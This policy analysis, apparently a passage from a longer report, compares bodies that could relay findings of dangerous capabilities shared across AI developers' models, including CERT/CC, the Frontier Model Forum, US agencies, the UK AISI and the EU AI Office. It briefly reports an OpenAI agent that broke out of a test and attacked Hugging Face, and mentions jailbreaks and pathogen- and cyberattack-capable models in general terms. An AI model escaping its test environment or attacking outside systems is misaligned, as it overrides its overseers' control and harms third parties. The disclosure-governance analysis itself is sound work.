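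CERT/CC has the widest reach. The seven recipients it contacted included a Chinese company, a French one and the distributor of xAI's model. It has no commercial stake in AI, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors its advisories, which might put off developers in China. However, the only company with a published reply in this case was Chinese.

CERT/CC's weaknesses as a coordinator are verification and leverage over developers. Anyone with an account can check a jailbreak by trying it, but to check a claim about pathogen work, CERT/CC would have to borrow virologists and ask each developer for an unrestricted model, and it has no public record of doing either. Publishing an advisory gave it little leverage even over jailbreaks, since six of the seven companies still had no statement in the advisory when CERT/CC last revised it, four days after release.

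### The Frontier Model Forum

The rules of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) fit a dangerous capability much better. The FMF launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Its early efforts were modest, such as helping to notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. It also spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of a formal agreement. The FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all the members had signed it.

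The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and this category includes information about who is behind them. "Capabilities of concern" are those that could cause large-scale harm to society, and the FMF's examples relate to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. A finding that several models can guide someone through making a pathogen belongs in this last category, so the agreement covers it whether or not a working capability counts as a flaw.

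The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. Members may use it to detect threats, improve safeguards, monitor for misuse, prepare incident responses and find weaknesses in their own systems. They may also use it for safety evaluations, safety research, internal safety policies, and safety-specific work on the models themselves, such as generating data to fine-tune a model that has a known safety gap.

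The list of permitted uses does not include making a model better at biology, which is an important protection against a recipient that treats the notice as a tip. But some permitted uses could still help with that. If a notice describes a laboratory task that a rival's model can complete, the recipient is allowed to build an evaluation from it, and the same evaluation is useful for measuring progress when training a model to do the task. Employees who read the notice will also remember that a model can do it. The brief, the original announcement and the FMF's later progress report mention no audit or penalty for misuse, though the signed text may contain them. Without them, members would have to trust one another not to pass what their safety teams learn to the teams that improve the models.

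In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could serve either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. The report contains no example of a shared capability finding. The FMF might have good reasons not to mention one, but outsiders have no evidence that members have ever shared one through this channel. The closest evidence is Anthropic's statement that major developers share the Virology Capabilities Test through the FMF, which is a test rather than a result.

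In April 2026, members also exchanged information about model copying, in which a company trains its own model on answers from a competitor's model. This was probably easier to agree on than sharing capability findings would be, because every member loses when others copy its models, whereas a finding about a dangerous capability embarrasses the members whose models have it. The exchange may make the FMF less credible to developers outside it, since a company that suspects members of sharing information about it would have reason to distrust their warnings.

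Several of the companies a finder would need to reach are outside the FMF. CERT/CC contacted seven companies about the jailbreaks, and three of them, DeepSeek, Mistral and X, are not members. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the FMF, which is true only if Chinese companies are excluded. Z.ai, the maker of the open-weight GLM-5.3, is not a member either. The FMF planned in February to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working to expand the arrangement.

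Some of the missing companies have signed another pledge. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised early warnings and some independent testing of their models. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. A convener could still quote the pledge when asking Mistral or Cohere to respond.

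The agreement also leaves out finders who do not work for a member. An academic would have to persuade a member, or the FMF's staff, to take up the finding. Sharing is voluntary, so a member could keep the finding quiet.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under government oversight. As TechCentral describes the plan, AI companies would fund the body and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of biological, cyber and deception risks. If the tests proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of selling in the United States. Start-ups and academic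 systems would be exempt.

The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the idea, and Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

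Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government-backed version stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch or a chief executive by early December 2026.

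The fullest public account of the plan is a Chinese article by Li Jia (李佳) for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises The Information's reporting. The Authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing for the government, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

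None of these functions involves passing a capability finding from one developer to the others. The incident rules might not cover it, since a model can have a dangerous capability for months before anyone misuses it. But if the Authority did test models, it would test several developers' models under the same conditions before release and could see at once that they shared a capability. No other convener outside government could check a class-wide finding so easily.

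Li reports that the group did not expect to include Meta or most makers of open models in the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models crossed a capability threshold, and the Authority would write the benchmarks used to determine whether they had. TechCentral objected that Hassabis's version did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The same objection applies to the version without government backing.

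Nobody has yet explained what the Authority could do to a company that ignored it. FINRA's power comes from US law, which requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels cannot carry on its business. An AI company could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its models. The Authority might gain some influence by certifying auditors, because the signatories of a separate White House accord agreed to hire external ones. But The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to do so by 31 December 2026, and the Authority may not exist by then.

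### A coordination centre and a common report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a disclosure coordination centre, separate from the developers, that would send each report of an AI flaw to everyone it concerns. No such centre appears to exist yet. The paper argues that flaws often transfer between companies' systems and that outsiders need a shared way to report them. It also proposes standard report forms and legal protection for good-faith researchers.

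FLARE-AI, a reporting tool whose development Longpre led in 2026, handles part of the coordination because one form can reach several competing developers. It works well for a jailbreak, or for a flaw that the researcher wants on record.

FLARE-AI would make it too easy to send a report of a dangerous capability. It leaves the choice of recipients to the researcher and doesn't check the claim. The possible recipients include incident databases, which collect and often publish reports, so one careless selection could send them hazardous evidence. A researcher could still use the form safely by describing the finding in general terms and asking the recipients for a secure way to send the details.

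Unlike the tool, a staffed centre could keep up-to-date contacts at developers inside and outside the FMF, ask a second team to repeat the tests, and remind companies that had not replied. Its independence would depend on who paid for it. Money from the largest developers would give it the same conflict of interest as the FMF, and government money might make foreign developers wary, though CERT/CC has managed with a government sponsor. The centre would take years to earn the trust that CERT/CC already has, and at first it would have no more leverage than the researcher who sent the report.

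### The finder acting alone

The simplest arrangement is for the finder to contact the developers directly. The Virology Capabilities Test team did this and got a response even from xAI, which was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The number of people who knew could stay small, since no intermediary handled the evidence.

The finder had no standing to ask the companies to agree on a common response. Developers receive many alarming messages from strangers, so the person who reads the security inbox might not pass on a report from a finder without SecureBio's reputation.

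A finder also has interests of its own. Academics gain from publishing first and from striking results, which encourages them to set the threshold that makes the list of affected models longest. Security companies that sell testing can win customers with a frightening notice. A non-profit tester that relies on developers for early access to models without safeguards may soften a notice to avoid losing that access. Replication by a second team helps guard against exaggeration, but it cannot reveal that a finder decided not to send a notice. A finder can reduce that risk by telling someone without a commercial interest as soon as the replication is complete, so that the finder is not the only one deciding whether to stay silent.

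### When the finder is a rival

A developer may discover a dangerous capability in its own model and suspect that competitors' models have it too. Such a developer is often the best-qualified finder because it has the specialists, can test its own model without safeguards, and knows how much elicitation was necessary. But it can test competitors' models only as an ordinary customer would, so it can usually confirm the capability only in its own model.

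A developer that finds the capability has a conflict of interest. It might be tempted to overstate the finding, because a warning could persuade a rival to delay a release or draw a regulator's attention to the rival's product. Or it might say nothing, because a warning would show competitors what is possible and roughly how it was achieved. Recipients will know about both temptations, so they may treat a truthful warning as a commercial manoeuvre.

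Developers have nevertheless told outsiders about discoveries that were awkward for everyone. In late November 2026, Anthropic said that its models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematical problems that some encryption relies on, though it was not yet practical. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that top AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptographic systems in use. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, including Apple, Microsoft and Cloudflare, issued a joint statement that evening supporting the government's call to move to newer encryption standards. The Times of Israel's *‘Do not underestimate’* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that his company "were briefed on something" and could not give all the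 details yet.

This is the most encouraging example of competitors cooperating over an AI discovery, but it was an easier case than a shared pathogen capability. The weakness was in encryption that organisations everywhere use, so the companies did not have to admit that their own models needed restricting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already issued replacement standards, so the joint statement could tell people to adopt them. The announcement also came from the NSA, which none of the companies competes with.

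According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Musk suggested in September that competing companies test one another's models before release. Mutual testing would reveal shared capabilities early, and each company would hesitate to exaggerate the dangers of a competitor's model if that competitor was about to test its own. However, companies could also be lenient with one another for the same reason, and each would learn in detail what its competitors' unreleased models can do. The arrangement would be credible only if an outside body received all the results.

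### The case for industry-run bodies, and the incumbency objection

The Frontier Model Forum bases its case for running the exchange within the industry mainly on trust. Companies share sensitive information voluntarily, and in a 2026 brief the Forum argues that the value of sharing falls quickly if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It warns against making participation in a sharing forum trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. It also argues that a narrow agreement brings together the people who build the defences. This last argument is strong for a dangerous capability, because only the developer can test its closed model without safeguards and change the filters around it. Telling its engineers directly is also quicker than going through an intermediary who has to explain the biology.

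The evidence that this works comes from the FMF itself, which calls its first year's results "promising" and says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms. It has not published examples detailed enough for outsiders to check.

The main objection is that such a body protects the companies that run it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that developers' requests for antitrust exemptions might be seen as "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Fladgate says he worried about entrenching the few companies already at the frontier. Li reports that some people in the industry feared the Standards Authority would become a barrier to entry and that makers of open models would have little say in its standards. Someone who had worked with the FMF doubted that new organisations solve much, because companies and officials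 sometimes create them in response to public concern.

Some people who distrust the industry don't want a government body either. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator under White House control. Hassabis's original design included some protection against capture, with a mostly independent board, seats for open-source representatives and exemptions for small developers. It is unclear how much of this survives in the version without government oversight.

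The incumbency objection is less serious for a private notice than for a licensing standard, because a company outside the FMF that misses a warning can still sell its model. But the company loses time to strengthen its safeguards, which leaves people at risk for longer. If six members fix their models and a non-member does not, users who want the dangerous help will move to the non-member. An exclusive body can therefore do its job well and leave the public little safer, so the FMF's narrow membership matters more than its motives.

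A company can be left out for a good reason, such as a history of leaks, but a competitor should not make that decision. The finder can avoid this problem by keeping the full list of recipients and giving the FMF only the part that concerns its members.

### Matching the convener to the finding

| Convener | Reach | Independence | Verification | Secrecy | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Wide, including DeepSeek and Mistral | No commercial stake, but a US government sponsor | Good for jailbreaks, unproven for capabilities | Long experience of embargoes | Publication |
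| FMF | Six members | Run for its members | Members can test their own models | Legal agreement with limits on use | None public |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Three founders at first | Founded by the companies it would assess | Potentially the best, if it tests models | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Coordination centre (proposed) | Potentially wide | Depends on its funding | Would need outside testers | Would need to earn trust | Probably only publication |
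| Finder alone | Good if the finder is well known | Interested in publicity or continued access | Has done the testing, but needs a second team | Fewest people | Reputation and publication |
| Rival developer | Good within the FMF | Worst | Strong on its own model only | Competitors learn its methods | Almost none |

Suppose an independent tester, rather than the UK AISI, had privately found in May 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could complete the 32-step network attack. Both companies are FMF members, so the FMF would be a sensible way to reach them. It could also ask Google and Meta, whose models had no listed runs, to test for the same capability. Neither xAI nor Z.ai is a member. CERT/CC has contacted X about Grok before and could do so again, but nobody has an established channel to Z.ai, whose open-weight models were likely to reach a similar level within months.

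The tester should therefore divide the work. It would keep the evidence and the master list, and commission the replication. The FMF would handle disclosure to its members under the agreement's limits on use. CERT/CC would contact the others with a short message that gives the general area of concern and a secure address for replies, but not the method. The tester should lead in this case, because it is the only one of the three that both knows all the recipients and has no model on the list. A finder without staff or experience could ask CERT/CC to lead instead.

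The arrangement has good reach and keeps the FMF's competitors from depending on the FMF, but it adds no leverage. If Z.ai did not reply, or if a member read the notice and changed nothing, neither the FMF nor CERT/CC could compel a response, and the tester's only leverage would be the threat of publication.

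## Bringing governments in

Some governments can make a developer respond to a notice. They can also warn people developers may not think to contact, such as hospital planners and companies that make DNA to order. But a finder who tells officials about a dangerous capability can't control what they do with the information, and they may use it for intelligence work or foreign policy.

### What a government can add and what it can spoil

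Testers can show that several models help with a step in making a pathogen, but they usually don't know whether any hostile group has tried to make one, or at which step it failed. Intelligence agencies sometimes know. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that developers need this knowledge to design safeguards against real threats. Hersman, who once directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects the group of company staff with security clearances to stay small and limited to US citizens. Her partial remedy is the "tear line", where officials write a less secret version of a report to share more widely.

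A government can also prepare defences. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) lists steps officials could take after a warning, such as checking whether the electricity grid needs better protection, asking DNA companies to improve their screening, or alerting allied governments. Officials could also order tests of other models of a similar scale to find out how far the capability has spread. A finder with evidence about two developers needs those tests but can't order anyone to hand over a model.

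Senior officials can also bring competitors together quickly. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the cyber risks of Anthropic's new model. An academic with the same information might have waited months for such a meeting.

The clearest example of how officials can undermine disclosure comes from software. The NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, found a flaw in Windows and used it for years before telling Microsoft. A tool exploiting the flaw leaked, and in May 2017 criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals among many other victims. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for government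 use. No comparable procedure for AI capabilities appears to be public, although the temptation to keep them for government use is at least as strong. A software flaw loses most of its value to a spy agency once the vendor repairs it, whereas a model that can attack networks stays useful.

Politics can also interfere. In late May 2026, President Trump was about to sign an executive order on advanced AI, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that officials cancelled the ceremony after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies would receive notices about dangerous capabilities, were able to delay the government's plans for handling such capabilities by about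 two weeks at most.

### Spectre and Meltdown: the government hears last

In software security, vendors usually decide whether to tell a government about a flaw. This happened with Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in the design of most modern processors. Google's researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The companies worked on fixes in private until the news leaked early and they published on 3 January 2018.

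That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news.

Members of Congress asked the companies why they had not told the US government about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws before the flaws became public. In letters that Reuters reported in February 2018, Intel told lawmakers it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had left the decision about telling the government to the chipmakers. At a Senate hearing in July, Senator Bill Nelson said it was highly likely that the Chinese government had known about the flaws. An Arm executive told the senators that the company had notified customers in China so that they could work on the fixes.

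Nobody at the hearing proved that Beijing had learned anything. The companies also had an ordinary reason to tell Lenovo and Alibaba, which had products to repair. But the US government had computers to repair too, and the vendors left it off their list because nobody was responsible for asking which public bodies needed to know.

Intel's explanation would be a poor rule for AI. Developers who waited for signs of misuse would tell officials too late, because a notice about a dangerous capability does the most good before anyone has misused it. A better argument for keeping a government out is that its own hackers might want to use the flaw. That argument also applies to AI capabilities, and it is a reason to choose carefully which part of a government to tell.

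### The 2024 proposal for a government clearinghouse

O'Brien and colleagues tried to work out in advance who should report a dangerous capability, and to whom. They interviewed 66 people from governments, AI companies, research groups and universities, and adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure to "dual-use capabilities," which could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders. Under their proposal, whoever finds such a capability reports it to a coordinator inside the US government, and the coordinator passes serious reports to the people who can respond.

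A developer's own testing team, a contracted evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester could find the capability. The proposal asks Congress to require developers of the most capable models to report and to create a voluntary channel for everyone else, including whistleblowers. Interviewees gave several reasons why people don't report. Companies fear that officials will leak their secrets. A researcher might commit a crime by receiving nuclear weapons information from a model, and confirming some capabilities, such as designing an illegal drug, might require making the drug.

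A report would name the developer and the exact model, give the results of all dangerous-capability tests, describe current and planned safeguards, and detail the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which O'Brien and colleagues exclude because thieves could use them to build competing systems. Leaving them out also makes the report less useful to a rival if someone passes it on.

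The clearinghouse receives reports, sorts them by urgency and sends each one to the right agency. It needs technical expertise, good relationships with companies and agencies, independence from any one party, and very strong security. The proposal estimates 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and an initial budget of about $8 million for 15 staff. At the upper end, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year, which leaves time to sort them but not to test the claims, so the receiving agencies would have to do the testing.

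The president or Congress would name a lead agency for each type of risk, and that agency would assemble a standing working group of officials, companies and outside experts. Health and Human Services would lead on biological weapons, Homeland Security on chemical weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would lead on cyberattacks and on deception and political manipulation. No agency is obviously responsible for models that act autonomously, so the clearinghouse would lead on those. Because each group would already exist when a report arrives, the coordinator could send the report to all its members at once. If a threat could kill hundreds of people, the president and the National Security Council should hear about it too.

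**Where it would sit.** The proposal considers four homes within the government. Their positions have changed a good deal since 2024.

| Candidate | Reasons given in 2024 | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Already received some reports from developers, and knows AI hardware from running export controls | Trump revoked the 2023 order behind those reports in January 2025 |
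| US AI Safety Institute | AI expertise, and no role as a regulator | Became CAISI in 2025 and has signed more testing agreements |
| CISA | Experience of sharing threat information with infrastructure operators | Lost about a third of its staff and is rehiring |
| Energy Department's technology office | Access to national laboratories and classified test facilities | No public role as a clearinghouse |

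O'Brien and colleagues also consider a body outside government, similar to CERT/CC, which could start without new legislation and hire more easily. They prefer a government office because the information concerns national security and needs strong protection.

In their example, a developer discovers midway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens security while agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

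According to the proposal, disclosure can succeed only if malicious actors either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Both conditions are harder to meet when several companies' models have the capability, and limiting access is impossible if one of those models is open-weight.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also says little about telling the other developers. It counts AI companies among those who should respond, and a footnote mentions checking that peer companies' models don't pose the same danger. But its reporting channels mainly run from the finder to the government and then to the agencies. A coordinator that received a report about one developer would have to decide for itself whether to ask the others. The proposal covers only US companies, US law and the US government, so it offers no procedure for a finding that involves a French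 or Chinese developer.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Much of what the cyber example describes happened in April 2026, without a clearinghouse. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. In *Project Glasswing*, its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. It gave access to selected defenders, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

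AISI tested the model and published results that month, so outsiders did not have to rely on Anthropic's account. This was better than the proposal required. The arrangement was also quick, because a developer can restrict its own model without asking anyone.

But by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed AISI's simulated network attack. The head start, at least over a rival American company, had lasted a few weeks rather than the year that O'Brien and colleagues allowed for. Defenders can fix many flaws in a few weeks, but banks and utilities often take longer to install the fixes.

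The choice of partners also shows the limits of one developer acting alone. Google and Microsoft build AI models, but Anthropic included them because they maintain software that attackers target. It did not name OpenAI as a partner. A coordinator that treated the capability as one other developers' models might share would have asked OpenAI at once whether its next model could do the same, and might have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict access in the same way. Anthropic had no authority to ask and little reason to expect an answer.

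On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Hersman writes that Anthropic disputed the decision and said the jailbreak that triggered it was narrow and did not work universally. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with officials. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes an export control ban on Anthropic, since lifted, and a White House request that OpenAI limit the release of its latest model. Gold calls the approach "seemingly haphazard".

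The government may have had good reasons that it could not make public. But other developers saw that the company that briefed officials and held back its model in April took its models offline in June. Hersman says trust between the government and AI companies was low afterwards. She compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the players made up the rules as they went, and thinks better channels would have prevented much of the damage.

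### Who could take a report in Washington

The government now has more channels for receiving information about AI than it did in 2024, but none of them is the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, comes closest on the technical side. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body that does not regulate companies. The AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with some or all safeguards removed. CAISI also convenes a group of experts from other agencies, which could do some of the work the proposal assigns to working groups.

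These agreements solve one of the finder's main problems, because CAISI may already have the unrestricted models that a tester would otherwise have to request from each company. It can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025. Its list includes xAI, which the FMF's does not. But testing is voluntary, CAISI can't order a developer to change anything, and a developer could end its cooperation if a test caused it trouble.

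Executive Order 14409, issued in June, added a second testing route. Agencies develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities, and the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order forbids compulsory licensing. National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the government will ask to help choose the partners that get early access. Anthropic made that choice itself in April.

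The process covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not help a finder whose discovery concerns pathogens. The NSA's role also brings back the problem that a government may want the capability for itself. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack, and the agency that identifies the most capable models could use them itself.

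The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July. It coordinates the search for flaws, checks them and helps get repairs to infrastructure operators. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and that it discloses flaws through VINCE, the platform of the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Gold Eagle therefore deals with the flaws that AI models find, not the models' ability to find them. If someone reported that four companies' models can attack a corporate network, Gold Eagle would have no flaw to check or vendor to send a patch to.

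The launch of Gold Eagle also showed that new government bodies need time before they can safely receive disclosures. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run the initiative from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

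### The White House task force and the missing agency

The body with the most political authority is the president's AI task force. It is evidently the group that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The broadcaster CNA reported that when the task force met on 12 November 2026, its vice chair, the Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

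Such standards would fill a gap. After an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. But like the Standards Authority's planned incident rules, the standards would probably miss a dangerous capability that several models share but nobody has misused, unless they also covered test results.

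The 2024 proposal named CISA to lead on cyberattacks, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that public discussions of the task force had left the agency out. Experts told Geller that this could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. CISA's staff know those operators, so if a finding meant that water companies needed to disconnect some equipment within a week, the task force would have to borrow CISA's contacts or build its own.

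CISA still works on AI and helps run Gold Eagle, but it has lost many of the people a finder might have known. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA had added more than 200 people by late November and expected more than 400 others in the coming months. In September, about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearance. Johnson's (2026) *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes an August report in which advocates of a larger role for CISA called on the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency. That would resemble the arrangement O'Brien and colleagues borrowed for their working groups, in which one agency looks after each sector.

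The White House is also moving its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* gives no completion date. A finder writing to Washington in December 2026 should therefore confirm that the office still exists and the contact still works there before sending any details.

### A fusion centre for classified threats

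Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where government analysts and AI company staff would exchange secret information. She models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines what different intelligence agencies know. The centre would run classified tests of AI models, warn companies about hostile groups, and receive reports of suspicious users and new capabilities. She would start with biology, because better channels already exist for cyber threats.

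The design is meant to address the companies' fears. Companies would send findings and suspicious prompts but no identifiable user records or trade secrets. Officials could not use the information to punish a company, and companies that shared in good faith would have some protection from liability. Companies and government would both help govern the centre, which would do no spying or police work of its own.

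These firewalls might have made the June dispute less likely, but they would be hard to maintain for a government that has just taken a company's models offline. If a developer told the centre that its model could help design a pathogen, officials who wanted to restrict the model would have to ignore what they knew or find the same evidence elsewhere. A strict firewall could prevent them from protecting the public, but a loose one would discourage companies from reporting. Hersman does not resolve this conflict, which any government recipient faces.

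The centre could also handle only part of a class-wide finding. It could brief the American developers, but few of their foreign employees. Hersman thinks that a fully joint body with allies would take too long to negotiate. She suggests links with Britain first and perhaps later with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. France, where Mistral is based, is not a member, and China would not join.

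The centre remains a proposal. In July, Hersman called the next 120 days a critical opportunity to begin. The November task force meeting fell on the 120th day, and the topics its spokesperson described were incidents and cybersecurity.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK AISI can check whether several developers' models share a dangerous capability more readily than most governments can, because it already runs the same tests on several companies' models. It has no power to punish developers, which makes them more willing to cooperate, and the government it belongs to can put it in touch with intelligence agencies. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two governments have already handled sensitive results about more than one company.

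Britain has no law that would let the institute order a developer to change a model. Its relationship with the United States helps it reach American companies but gives Chinese developers a reason to be wary. The institute also belongs to an international network of similar bodies, whose members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU but not China. The network could repeat a test in several countries, although each extra institute involved could leak the finding.

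The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which applies to companies that offer models in the EU wherever they are based. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, impose fines and, in serious cases, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a model that poses a risk across the EU, so an outside finder may be able to reach the office through the panel.

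These powers cover American, French and Chinese developers, so the AI Office has the best legal reach of any body considered here. But a notice to a regulator may become evidence in a case, and developers might stop volunteering findings beyond what the law requires if each one could lead to an investigation. The office also depends on member states for most secret intelligence, and sharing a finding with 27 governments would be risky. It is better suited to acting on a confirmed finding than to hosting early discussions of an uncertain one.

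### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Until September 2026, there was no obvious way to report a finding about a Chinese developer through governments. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* gives Beijing's name for the talks, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

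A warning sent through the channel would carry more authority than one from any other body. If a forthcoming open-weight model from a Chinese company could carry out a dangerous attack, the American government could ask Beijing to have the developer delay the release, and Beijing could make the same request about an American model. Both governments have reason to fear a capability that anyone can download, because criminals could use it against either country.

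The US and Chinese governments would each suspect the other's motives. A warning from Washington might look like an attempt to slow a competitor, and a detailed one would give a rival state the capability. China already requires companies to report software flaws to the government, so a notice to a Chinese developer may reach officials even if the finder never uses the channel between the two governments. That channel exists for incidents, and neither government has said publicly whether it covers capabilities that nobody has misused. A private finder can't use it directly and would have to persuade one of the governments to pass on the message.

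### Who could receive a finding about several countries' developers

Suppose a university team has good evidence that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Z.ai can all guide a user through a dangerous step in growing a pathogen. The team might approach these official bodies.

| Recipient | Developers it can reach | Can it check the finding? | Can it make developers act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Anthropic, OpenAI and three others by agreement | Yes, often without safeguards, and it can download open-weight models | No |
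| White House task force | Mainly American companies | No testing role announced | Through political pressure |
| Gold Eagle | Makers of flawed software | Only software flaws | No |
| UK AISI | Several leading developers by agreement | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | Any company that offers its models in the EU | It has the power to evaluate models | Yes |
| US–China channel | Chinese and American companies, through their governments | No | If the government concerned chooses to |

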